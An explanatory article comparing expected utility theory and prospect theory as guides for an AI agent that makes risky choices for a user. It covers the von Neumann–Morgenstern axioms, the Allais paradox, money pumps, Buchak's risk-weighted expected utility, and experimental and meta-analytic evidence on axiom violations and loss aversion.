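# Expected utility or prospect theory: how an AI agent should choose for a person whose choices look irrational

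## What do expected utility and prospect theory each tell an agent to do?

Expected utility theory and prospect theory are the two best-known accounts of choice under risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early form of expected utility theory in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in 1944. It is the usual standard of rational choice in economics and philosophy, but people's choices often violate it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose when they face risks.

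That gap matters when an AI system (the agent) chooses for a person (the user). An agent that invests the user's savings, picks an insurance excess or books a flight with a tight connection must rank risky options on the user's behalf. If the user's own choices fit expected utility theory, the agent can adopt the preferences behind them unchanged. Otherwise, the two theories can lead the agent to opposite decisions about the same bet.

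### The axioms and what the theorem proves

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is a function that gives each outcome a number. Using the formula requires an account of where these numbers come from, and a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine them. In the holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent that ranking, so averages of those numbers are meaningless. Raising Cardiff's number can make one lottery's average overtake another's without changing the person's ranking of the cities.

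Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this, as Frank Ramsey had in 1926, by using lotteries to measure utility. The person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, which carries the same information because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. An agent therefore cannot tell from these numbers whether one user cares more about a holiday than another does.

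The procedure presupposes that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences, the axioms, which Demski lists in the Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
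- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* has this condition under the name "substitution axiom".

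The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Completeness and transitivity let her rank all the options in a single order. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. Independence matters most because it makes each outcome count in proportion to its probability, and most people violate it in the choices Maurice Allais published in 1953.

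An agent learns about a user largely by watching her choose. A person who must pick one of two options will pick one, so her behaviour satisfies completeness automatically, but her judgement may not, because she may have no settled view on which of two very different lives is better.

The theorem also does not prove two claims that people often read into it. The first is that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, which takes a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. The second is that utility is a quantity in the person's mind, such as how much she wants something. Thoma (2023) points out in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that the utility function represents preferences, and that whether it also measures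 how strongly the person values outcomes is an open question.

### Expected money, expected utility and risk neutrality about value

Bernoulli argued that a person should maximise the average utility of the money they might win, not the average amount of money. His example was the St Petersburg gamble, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize is $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the average prize, and there are infinitely many possible lengths, so the average is infinite. An agent that maximised expected money would therefore pay any amount to play on a person's behalf, although nobody would pay much to play themselves.

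If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a person's utility function is concave and she is risk averse about money. She is risk neutral if the function is a straight line and risk seeking if it is convex (summarised in Naudé, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*). A risk-averse person can therefore maximise expected utility by buying fire insurance, even though she loses money on it on average.

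Risk neutrality about value itself is a separate matter, which Thoma isolates with an invented case. The Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100, and is indifferent between that gamble and 45 cookies for certain. If 0 cookies have a utility of 0 and 100 cookies a utility of 1, then u(45) = 0.5, although he values 45 cookies only 45% as much as 100. His utility function is therefore curved, even though the value he places on cookies is linear in their number. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies in the same way but is indifferent at 50, so her utility function is linear. Both can satisfy all four axioms. They differ in their pure risk attitude, which is the caution or boldness that remains after allowing for how much a person values each outcome.

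An agent that gambled the Monster's cookies because it thought expected utility theory required it to would have misunderstood the theory, which is easy to do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) says that maximising expected utility requires strict risk neutrality, but adds in a footnote that the theory can capture risk aversion. The paper's example is two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each can choose between an even chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant and a certain table at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant.

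Whether Kate has departed from expected utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means how much she values each dinner, and a failed evening counts as zero, then she has passed up the higher average. If it means the number that the theorem assigns, she has not departed from it. Her choice is evidence that, on that scale, the fashionable dinner scores no more than twice the mediocre one. The same distinction applies to Clatterbuck and colleagues' comparison of an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 with an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001. Both average 4.5. If the units are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a person who satisfies the axioms must be indifferent, since the units already reflect her caution. If the units are amounts of satisfaction, she may strongly prefer the small bet and still satisfy the axioms.

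### The parts of prospect theory

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out cumulative prospect theory, the version most researchers now use. The theory changes the expected utility formula in two ways. First, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, whereas in expected utility theory they value the total they end up with. Second, they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of its probability.

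With the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the value of a gain or loss of x dollars is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the step from $100 to $200 matters less than the step from nothing to $100. This encourages caution with gains but gambling with losses, because a second $100 lost hurts less than the first. The multiplier λ, which sets the strength of loss aversion, makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

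The weighting function for gains is:

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The formula for losses is the same, except that the parameter is 0.69 instead of 0.61. A parameter of 1 would leave the probability unchanged. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, an even chance gets 42% and a 95% chance gets 79%. Small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%. It is less reliable closer to zero because people either greatly exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, which is a problem when applying it to rare disasters.

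"Cumulative" refers to how the weights apply when an option has several outcomes. The weight on the best gain is w⁺ of its probability. The weight on each lesser gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die that pays its face value in dollars on an even number and costs its face value on an odd one. Each face has a probability of 0.167, but with the 1992 parameters the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.239, the $4 prize 0.097 and the $2 prize 0.085. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it could imply a preference for an option that another one beats outright.

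All these numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between hypothetical gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the qualitative pattern than on the parameters. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern: they were bold with unlikely gains and likely losses, and cautious with likely gains and unlikely losses. The median participant valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. Under the fitted curves, a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, which is an average loss of $128. An agent that acted on those curves would accept up to $28 in extra average losses to the user for the chance of losing nothing.

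In prospect theory, the reference point matters even when the final outcomes are identical. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives Kahneman's example of Anthony, who owns $1 million, and Betty, who owns $4 million. Each can choose between ending up with $2 million for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they share a utility function over wealth, expected utility theory predicts the same choice for both. Prospect theory treats Anthony as facing gains and Betty as facing losses, so according to the textbook, he would take the certain $2 million and she would gamble.

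The 1992 parameters match the prediction from the theory's general shape for Betty, but not for Anthony. They make the gamble worth as much to him as a sure gain of about $1.12 million, which is more than the $1 million he would gain from the sure option. Under these parameters he is risk averse, since the gamble's average gain is $1.5 million, but not enough to decline it. The stakes are far larger than the few hundred dollars in the 1992 experiment, so the $1.12 million figure should not be taken seriously as a forecast. It does show that an agent using the theory's formulas can make a different prediction about the same person than one using its general shape.

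### An even chance to win $200 or lose $100

Suppose someone offers the user a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The average result is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = +$50.

Over such a small range, almost any plausible utility function for wealth is close to a straight line. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, the bet is worth as much as a sure $49.78 to a user who owns $50,000. With this function, rejecting the bet would have the higher expected utility only if she owned less than $200 in total. An agent that maximises expected utility with such a function would therefore accept the bet.

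Prospect theory, with the 1992 medians, gives:

| | Value | Decision weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $200 | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 0.421 | 44.5 |
| Lose $100 | −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5 | 0.454 | −58.8 |
| Total | | | −14.2 |

The total is negative, so prospect theory predicts that the user refuses. The −14.2 is in units of value, not dollars, and is equivalent to a sure loss of about $8. The predicted refusal is due almost entirely to loss aversion. If λ were 1 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be +18.4. It becomes negative once λ rises above roughly 1.7.

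The students whose choices supplied the parameters were more willing to bet than the fitted formula implies. When Tversky and Kahneman asked them how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the median answer was $202, so the median participant would be almost indifferent to this bet. Under the formula, the gain would have to be about $274. The two figures can differ because the formula combines the medians of separate parameters, which need not reproduce the median choice. An agent that based its decisions on the published parameters would therefore be more cautious than the median student.

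### Predicting a user and choosing for one

Decision theorists distinguish normative theories, which state how an ideally rational person would choose, from descriptive theories, which state how people do choose. They separate both from prescriptive advice, which is for a real person who has limited attention and may dread losses whatever the normative theory implies. Economists long used expected utility as both a normative and a descriptive theory, and Tversky and Kahneman argued that it fails as a description. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the subject to the questions of how a person ought to act and what her actions reveal about her mind. An agent that chooses for a user has to address both questions, because it must work out what she wants before it can pursue it.

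Poole and Mackworth accept that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, but they deny that this makes it the best theory for an artificial agent to choose by. They add that an agent that interacts with people should take into account how people reason. Their chapter then assumes utility theory for the agent, which is ordinary practice in the field. Naudé explains that AI researchers adopted expected utility from economics because they wanted systems that make rational decisions, and because almost any task can be written as maximising some expected utility.

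In the textbook's example, the twins Andy and Bobbie are indifferent between two jobs that are identical except that one comes with a $10,000 raise and the other with an extra day of holiday each month. They toss a coin, and Andy gets the raise and Bobbie the holiday. Later the company offers each of them $500 to swap. Utility theory predicts that they will accept, since they were indifferent before and would now be $500 better off. Prospect theory predicts that they will refuse, because Andy would now feel the swap as a loss of $10,000 and Bobbie as a loss of twelve days off. If Andy's agent handles the offer, prospect theory gives it good reason to expect that he would refuse. But whether the agent should refuse for him depends on his interests, which it can't determine just by predicting his choice accurately.

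An expected utility calculation can still include a forecast of the user's behavior as a fact about the world. Suppose an agent managing savings predicts that its user, being loss averse, will sell everything if her fund drops by a fifth. It can count that panic sale among the possible consequences of the riskier fund, with a probability attached, and may well choose the safer one as a result. The agent does not itself weight her losses by 2.25. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) divides the roles similarly in its simulations of strategic interaction, modeling the humans with prospect theory and the AI agents with expected utility.

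### The candidate policies

Besides predicting the user's choices, the agent needs a rule for acting when those choices violate the axioms. Five rules cover most of what researchers have proposed. The table applies each to the $200/$100 bet for a user whose choices match the 1992 medians.

| Policy | What the agent does | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Impose expected utility | Maximises expected utility with a function that its developer chose, for example one nearly linear in money | Accepts; worth about $50 |
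| Copy the user | Chooses as prospect theory predicts she would, with her loss aversion and probability weighting | Refuses |
| Correct, then maximise | Estimates her utilities with prospect theory, discards λ and the probability weights, and maximises expected utility with what remains | Accepts; worth about $37 |
| Fit the closest model | Finds the expected-utility model that departs least from her actual choices, and follows it | Depends on her other choices; may refuse |
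| Ask | Shows her the conflict and lets her settle it | Whatever she decides |

Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed the third policy, prospect-theory correction, in 2001 for cases in which an adviser cannot talk through the inconsistency with the client. The policy treats everything that λ and the weights contribute as error and keeps only the 0.88 curve. The $37 comes from that curve: 0.5 × 105.9 − 0.5 × 57.5 = 24.2, the value of a sure gain of about $37.

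Thoma favours the fourth policy, closest-fit expected utility, over the third, correction, and her reason follows from the Cookie Monster example. Suppose a user values each extra dollar equally but declines many risky bets. Correction would give her a linear utility function, so the agent would choose as if she were risk neutral about money, however she feels about risk. The closest-fitting model would give her a concave function, which would keep much of her caution. Both functions satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so the axioms can't decide between the two policies.

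The agent could ask the user what she wants, and Poole and Mackworth advise suspicion of any program that tells people what to do without asking. In Thoma's view, only the user can say which of the permissible ways of satisfying the axioms she would prefer, and an agent that has asked her has little left to override. But the agent's wording can change her answer, because people reverse their preferences when the same options appear as losses instead of gains. Tversky and Kahneman put such framing effects first in their list of findings that any descriptive theory must explain.

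## Is a person who breaks the axioms making a mistake?

Most of the policies just listed treat a choice that violates the axioms as something to replace, repair or at least query. That makes sense only if the choice is a mistake. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage at a colloquium in Paris. Savage's answers violated the version of expected utility theory he was developing, in which the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief.

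### The Allais choices

In the version that Clatterbuck and colleagues use, the first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people choose A and D, although the proportion varies between groups. A teacher who has asked his classes the question for many years reports that only about a third of students choose that pair (*The Noble Savage*, a 2010 post on the blog The Big Questions). None of the four options involves a loss, so loss aversion plays no part unless the person treats the certain million as her reference point.

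Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A person who maximises expected utility prefers A to B only if

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

She prefers D to C only if

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, which simplifies to 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two conditions contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices. If u₀ is 0 and u₁ is 1, choosing A requires u₅ to be below 1.1, and choosing D requires it to be above 1.1. A more concave utility function lowers u₅, which explains choosing A but not choosing D.

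### Savage's correction and Allais's reply

Savage explained what is wrong with the pair by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer one option in a pair to the other. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. The general rule is that if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it is his version of the independence axiom.

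*The Big Questions* recounts that Savage was still sure he preferred A, accepted that anyone with that preference would also be happier with C, and changed his second answer. He later wrote of the reversal, "I have corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with this remark. Savage conceded that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in one sense, but thought they can be in a subtler sense.

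Savage could also have satisfied the sure-thing principle by keeping D and switching from A to B. An agent whose user chooses A and D faces the same problem. The axioms rule out the pair but don't determine which choice she should change, and only switching from A to B would mean giving up a guaranteed million dollars.

Savage's reversal also does not show that he had preferred C all along, because people can reason their way to new preferences. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) defends his reasoning against a critique by the philosopher John Broome, who objects to arguments that assume people can reason their way into being rational. An agent that assigned a person a new preference before she had done the reasoning would be guessing.

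Allais thought such a person need not be making a mistake, because a prudent person may care about certainty itself. An extra 1% chance of winning nothing matters a great deal in the first choice, where the alternative is a guaranteed fortune, and much less in the second, where she will probably win nothing anyway. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 are relevant to the choice because they determine whether ticket 1 is the only ticket that could leave her with nothing.

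Expected utility theory can accommodate part of this. If the person would feel terrible about ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million, then ticket 1 has a worse outcome under B than under D, and her two choices no longer conflict. But the feeling may have to be very strong. If u₅ is 2, A has the higher expected utility only if that outcome's utility is below −9, on a scale where getting nothing without that feeling is 0 and $1 million is 1. If u₅ is 1.2, anything below −1 is enough. The adjustment is legitimate when the person really would feel that way, but a theorist who adds a feeling whenever a choice looks inconsistent can make any pattern of choice satisfy the axioms, so the axioms no longer rule anything out.

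The ticket table also assumes that C and D both lose on the same 89 tickets. Allais's options specify only probabilities, so D's ten winning tickets could instead be numbers 12 to 21, in which case C and D would never win together. This may matter to someone who minds missing a prize that the other option would have paid, but it won't matter to someone who looks only at the probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests recasting the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about transitivity and the reduction principle, the rule that preferences between uncertain options should depend only on their probability distributions over outcomes.

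### A money pump, step by step

A more practical argument for independence is that people who violate it will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

Suppose Ana prefers A to B. On the first eleven tickets, B gives her a gamble, G, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Suppose she would also choose G over a certain $1 million. Her two preferences violate independence, because A and B differ only on those eleven tickets, where A gives her a certain $1 million and B gives her G. A dealer can exploit these preferences as follows.

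1. Ana owns B. Before the draw, the dealer offers to exchange it for A for a fee of $1,000. She prefers A, so she pays. (If the exchange is worth less than that to her, the dealer asks for a smaller fee.)
2. The dealer draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, Ana receives $1 million. She would have received the same under B, so she has lost $1,000.
3. If the number is 11 or lower, Ana still has a certain $1 million coming to her. The dealer offers to exchange it for G for another $1,000. She prefers G, so she pays again. She now holds what B would have given her and has lost $2,000.

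Ana would have been at least $1,000 better off, whichever ticket was drawn, if she had refused both trades. Someone who chooses A and D but would take the certain million over G would lose money to the reverse of this scheme. She pays to exchange C for D before the draw, and if the number is 11 or lower, she pays again to exchange G for the million.

Ana can protect herself from this dealer by planning ahead. At step 1 she can foresee that she will take G if a low number comes up, so paying for A would leave her with B and less money. She therefore declines the first trade and loses nothing.

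She can still lose money under a different scheme. Suppose she already holds A and knows that the dealer will offer her G for free if the number is 11 or lower. She expects to accept, which would turn A into B. Since she prefers A, she pays $1,000 now to have the dealer withdraw the offer. She ends up with $999,000, when she could have had $1 million by turning down G. She would also pay to make her choice before hearing the dealer's announcement. Someone who maximises expected utility never has to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

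The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which Ana chooses A, resolves to stick to it, and turns G down when the dealer offers it. She then loses nothing under either scheme. The economist Mark Machina argued that this need not be stubbornness, because risks that a person has already run may reasonably affect how she values what remains. Critics reply that the other 89 tickets are irrelevant once the dealer has announced a low number. Ana would take G if she had reached the same position in any other way, they argue, so she can stick to her plan only by ignoring what she now prefers.

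An agent could carry out a resolute plan more reliably than Ana, since a program can execute it without reconsidering. But if Ana asks for G at step 3, the agent must still decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

The money pumps show that Ana can be exploited, not that she will lose money. Each pump works only if a dealer knows her preferences and controls the order of the offers. A household that buys one insurance policy a year is unlikely to meet such a dealer, but an agent that trades all day against other automated systems might.

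### Buchak's defence of choosing A and D

Lara Buchak gave the leading defence of such choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, develops the rank-dependent utility theory that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Thoma sets out the formula in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). With the outcomes ordered from worst (o₁) to best (oₙ), the value of an option is:

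REU = u(o₁) + r(P₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or something better, and so on up to Pₙ. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of getting it. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance counts for a quarter of its size instead of half, so the person gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

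With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the Allais options come out as follows:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses B and D, but a person with this risk function chooses A and D, the Allais pattern. In the first choice, the 1% risk of nothing reduces the value of B for this person by about 0.02, while the 10% chance of the larger prize adds only 0.01. In the second, both chances of winning are small and nearly equal, so they choose the larger prize.

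Cumulative prospect theory calculates its decision weights for gains in much the same way, but its weights describe how people choose. Buchak treats r as a reasonable part of a person's outlook. It reflects how much they care about securing a decent result compared with the chance of an excellent one. Because r expresses their attitude to risk, u can measure how much they value each outcome.

The difference matters for prospect-theory correction, which discards the probability weights as errors. If Buchak is right, some of what the agent discards may be an attitude the user is entitled to hold. Copying the user with published parameters wouldn't preserve that attitude either. With the 1992 medians, prospect theory gives B 1.49 times the value of A. The exponent of 0.88, which Tversky and Kahneman fitted to much smaller stakes, makes $5 million worth more than four times as much as $1 million.

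Caution like the Cookie Monster's doesn't require Buchak's theory, because a curved utility function can express it within the axioms. Thoma points out that expected utility theory can't accommodate patterns like Allais's in that way.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

Briggs objected in 2015 that preferences Buchak permits can lead a person through a series of choices to a result that is worse in every possible case than another she could have had. For example, with r(p) = p² and the utilities above, Ana prefers A to B by 1 to 0.99 but prefers G to a certain million by 1.65 to 1. The dealer can therefore exploit her as described, so the theory's defenders need either planning ahead or resolute choice to work.

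Pettigrew, also in 2015, argued that we need not abandon the axioms, because expected utility theory can represent every preference that Buchak's theory can, as long as outcomes include the risk the person took to get them. This extends the treatment of disappointment above to risk in general, but it makes utilities harder to measure. An outcome such as "nothing, from a gamble that had a 1% chance of nothing" cannot occur in any other gamble, so to measure its utility by the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, the person would have to compare lotteries that could not exist.

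In 2017 Thoma and Weisberg questioned whether Buchak's theory explains the Allais choices. The theory is about final outcomes, and receiving $1 million is not one, because many different lives could follow it. Once the calculation includes that uncertainty, even A is a gamble. Suppose the rest of the person's life will add between 0 and 2 units of utility, with every amount equally likely whatever she chooses. With r(p) = p², B now scores 1.71 against 1.67 for A, and D scores 0.75 against 0.74 for C, so she chooses B and D, as an expected-utility maximiser would. A defender of the theory could apply r only to the choice at hand and ignore the rest of the person's life, but would then have to explain where one choice ends and the next begins.

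### Do people change their choices when they see the conflict?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that researchers ask people whether their own choices were mistakes. Someone who revises a choice after learning which axiom it violates regards it as a mistake, while someone who stands by it regards it as rational. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that have used this approach and adds a new one.

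In the first of these studies, in 1968, MacCrimmon gave participants choices in which people tend to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them in person, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck count his study among those in which people often moved towards the axioms. But a participant may change her answer to please the expert who is discussing her apparent error with her.

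In 1974, Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Participants who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Few changed their answers, and the violations persisted. The study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

Two later experiments, which Herweg and colleagues discuss, followed the same approach to modern standards and also found that people often kept their original choices. In one, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money. Sixty violated the sure-thing principle at first, and 32 of them complied after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had complied, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that. The total number of violations barely changed. If changing an answer after reading an argument proved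 the original answer was a mistake, complying with the axiom would have been a mistake for 31 of these people.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid pressure from the experimenter by having participants choose the axioms themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw each axiom as a diagram with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each one, they decided whether to let the axiom determine a choice or to make it themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They then answered 33 lottery questions. Finally, they saw every conflict between an axiom they had selected and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

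When independence was presented as an abstract rule, 83% of participants selected it, and 75% of those then violated it at least once. As a control, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each axiom, a rule designed to make little sense, and 14% selected the reverse of independence. They later repeated the independence test online with 500 people. The table shows how participants dealt with violations of the rules they had selected. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few participants did something else.

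| Rule violated | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory (96 violations) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence, laboratory (29) | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Reverse of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Across all six axioms in the laboratory study, participants changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but warn against treating them all that way. The evidence is weaker for independence. Online participants changed their choices to fit its reverse as often as to fit independence itself, so some were probably just following whatever rule was on the screen. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were twice as likely to change their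 choices as to drop independence (36% to 17%), while those with above-average scores split almost evenly (27% to 30%). These are only correlations, but they give little support to the idea that people who think harder come to accept Savage's view.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They confirmed that people correct their choices to fit an axiom more readily than to fit its reverse for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the rule that adding an unchosen option to a menu should not change which of the others a person picks. They found no reliable effect for independence. They suggest that people may fail to spot violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, a person who leaves a conflict unresolved has not necessarily considered the axiom and rejected it. She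 may also be tired, since participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the nonsensical rules had made the real axioms look good by comparison. They dropped those rules and let all 237 participants revisit all their choices, even those that involved no conflict. They tested a restricted form of independence called branch independence, which says that replacing an outcome that two lotteries share should not change the choice between them. A and D violate this condition. Only 40% of participants wanted this rule to be used to make their choices, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study.

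Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant endorsed the axiom in the end and changed her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it in the end. Of the violations of branch independence that fit either definition, 90.6% were intentional. When the analysis included only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's had, the figure fell to 62.5%, not significantly different from an even split. "Intentional" may also be too strong, since a participant could decline to use the axiom simply because she preferred to choose for herself.

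Some options in the same experiment were plainly worse than their alternatives, because they offered no better chance of reaching any given amount of money and a lower chance of reaching some amounts. More than half the participants chose one of these at least once when a grid or a written list showed how the payoffs lined up. Another 112 people saw the same options as simple lists of payoffs and probabilities, and none of them chose a plainly worse one. So if a user picks such an option, an agent has good reason to show her the choice again in a clearer form. The clearer lists made little difference to violations of branch independence. Among the same 112 people, 86.5% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were still intentional.

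## Is loss aversion a bias or something the person values?

Prospect theory predicts that the user will refuse the $200/$100 bet mainly because of loss aversion. Her agent should accept the bet for her if loss aversion is a mistake about what losses will do to her, but refuse it if losses really are as bad for her as she expects. The dispute over the Allais choices does not settle how the agent should treat loss aversion.

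### How strong is loss aversion?

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the questions from the 1979 paper, with hypothetical sums scaled to local incomes. Sixteen of those questions had produced a clear preference in 1979, and the pooled answers favored the same option on 15 of them. Most effects (77%) were smaller than in the original. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for about 44%.

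These results support the general shape of prospect theory but provide little evidence about loss aversion, because each of the 1979 questions offered only gains or only losses. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both options equally and drops out of the comparison, so its size can't be estimated from the answers. The 1979 paper reported no experiments in support of loss aversion, as Collins notes in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, citing the researcher Eldad Yechiam.

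Measuring λ requires bets that mix gains with losses. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles dated 1992 to 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The distribution of estimates has a long upper tail, and the median in the working paper (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) is 1.69.

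A smaller 2018 meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found an average λ of 1.31. They used only published experiments whose raw data they could obtain, which left 19 estimates, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. Brown and colleagues instead took each paper's own estimate, whatever method had produced it. Which average an agent uses matters if it plans to copy the user. The table applies the 1992 formula to the $200/$100 bet with each value of λ, keeping everything else the same.

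| Source of λ | λ | Value of the bet | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walasek and colleagues, mean | 1.31 | +10.3 | Accept |
| Brown and colleagues, median | 1.69 | +0.4 | Nearly indifferent |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | −6.5 | Refuse |
| Tversky and Kahneman, median | 2.25 | −14.2 | Refuse |

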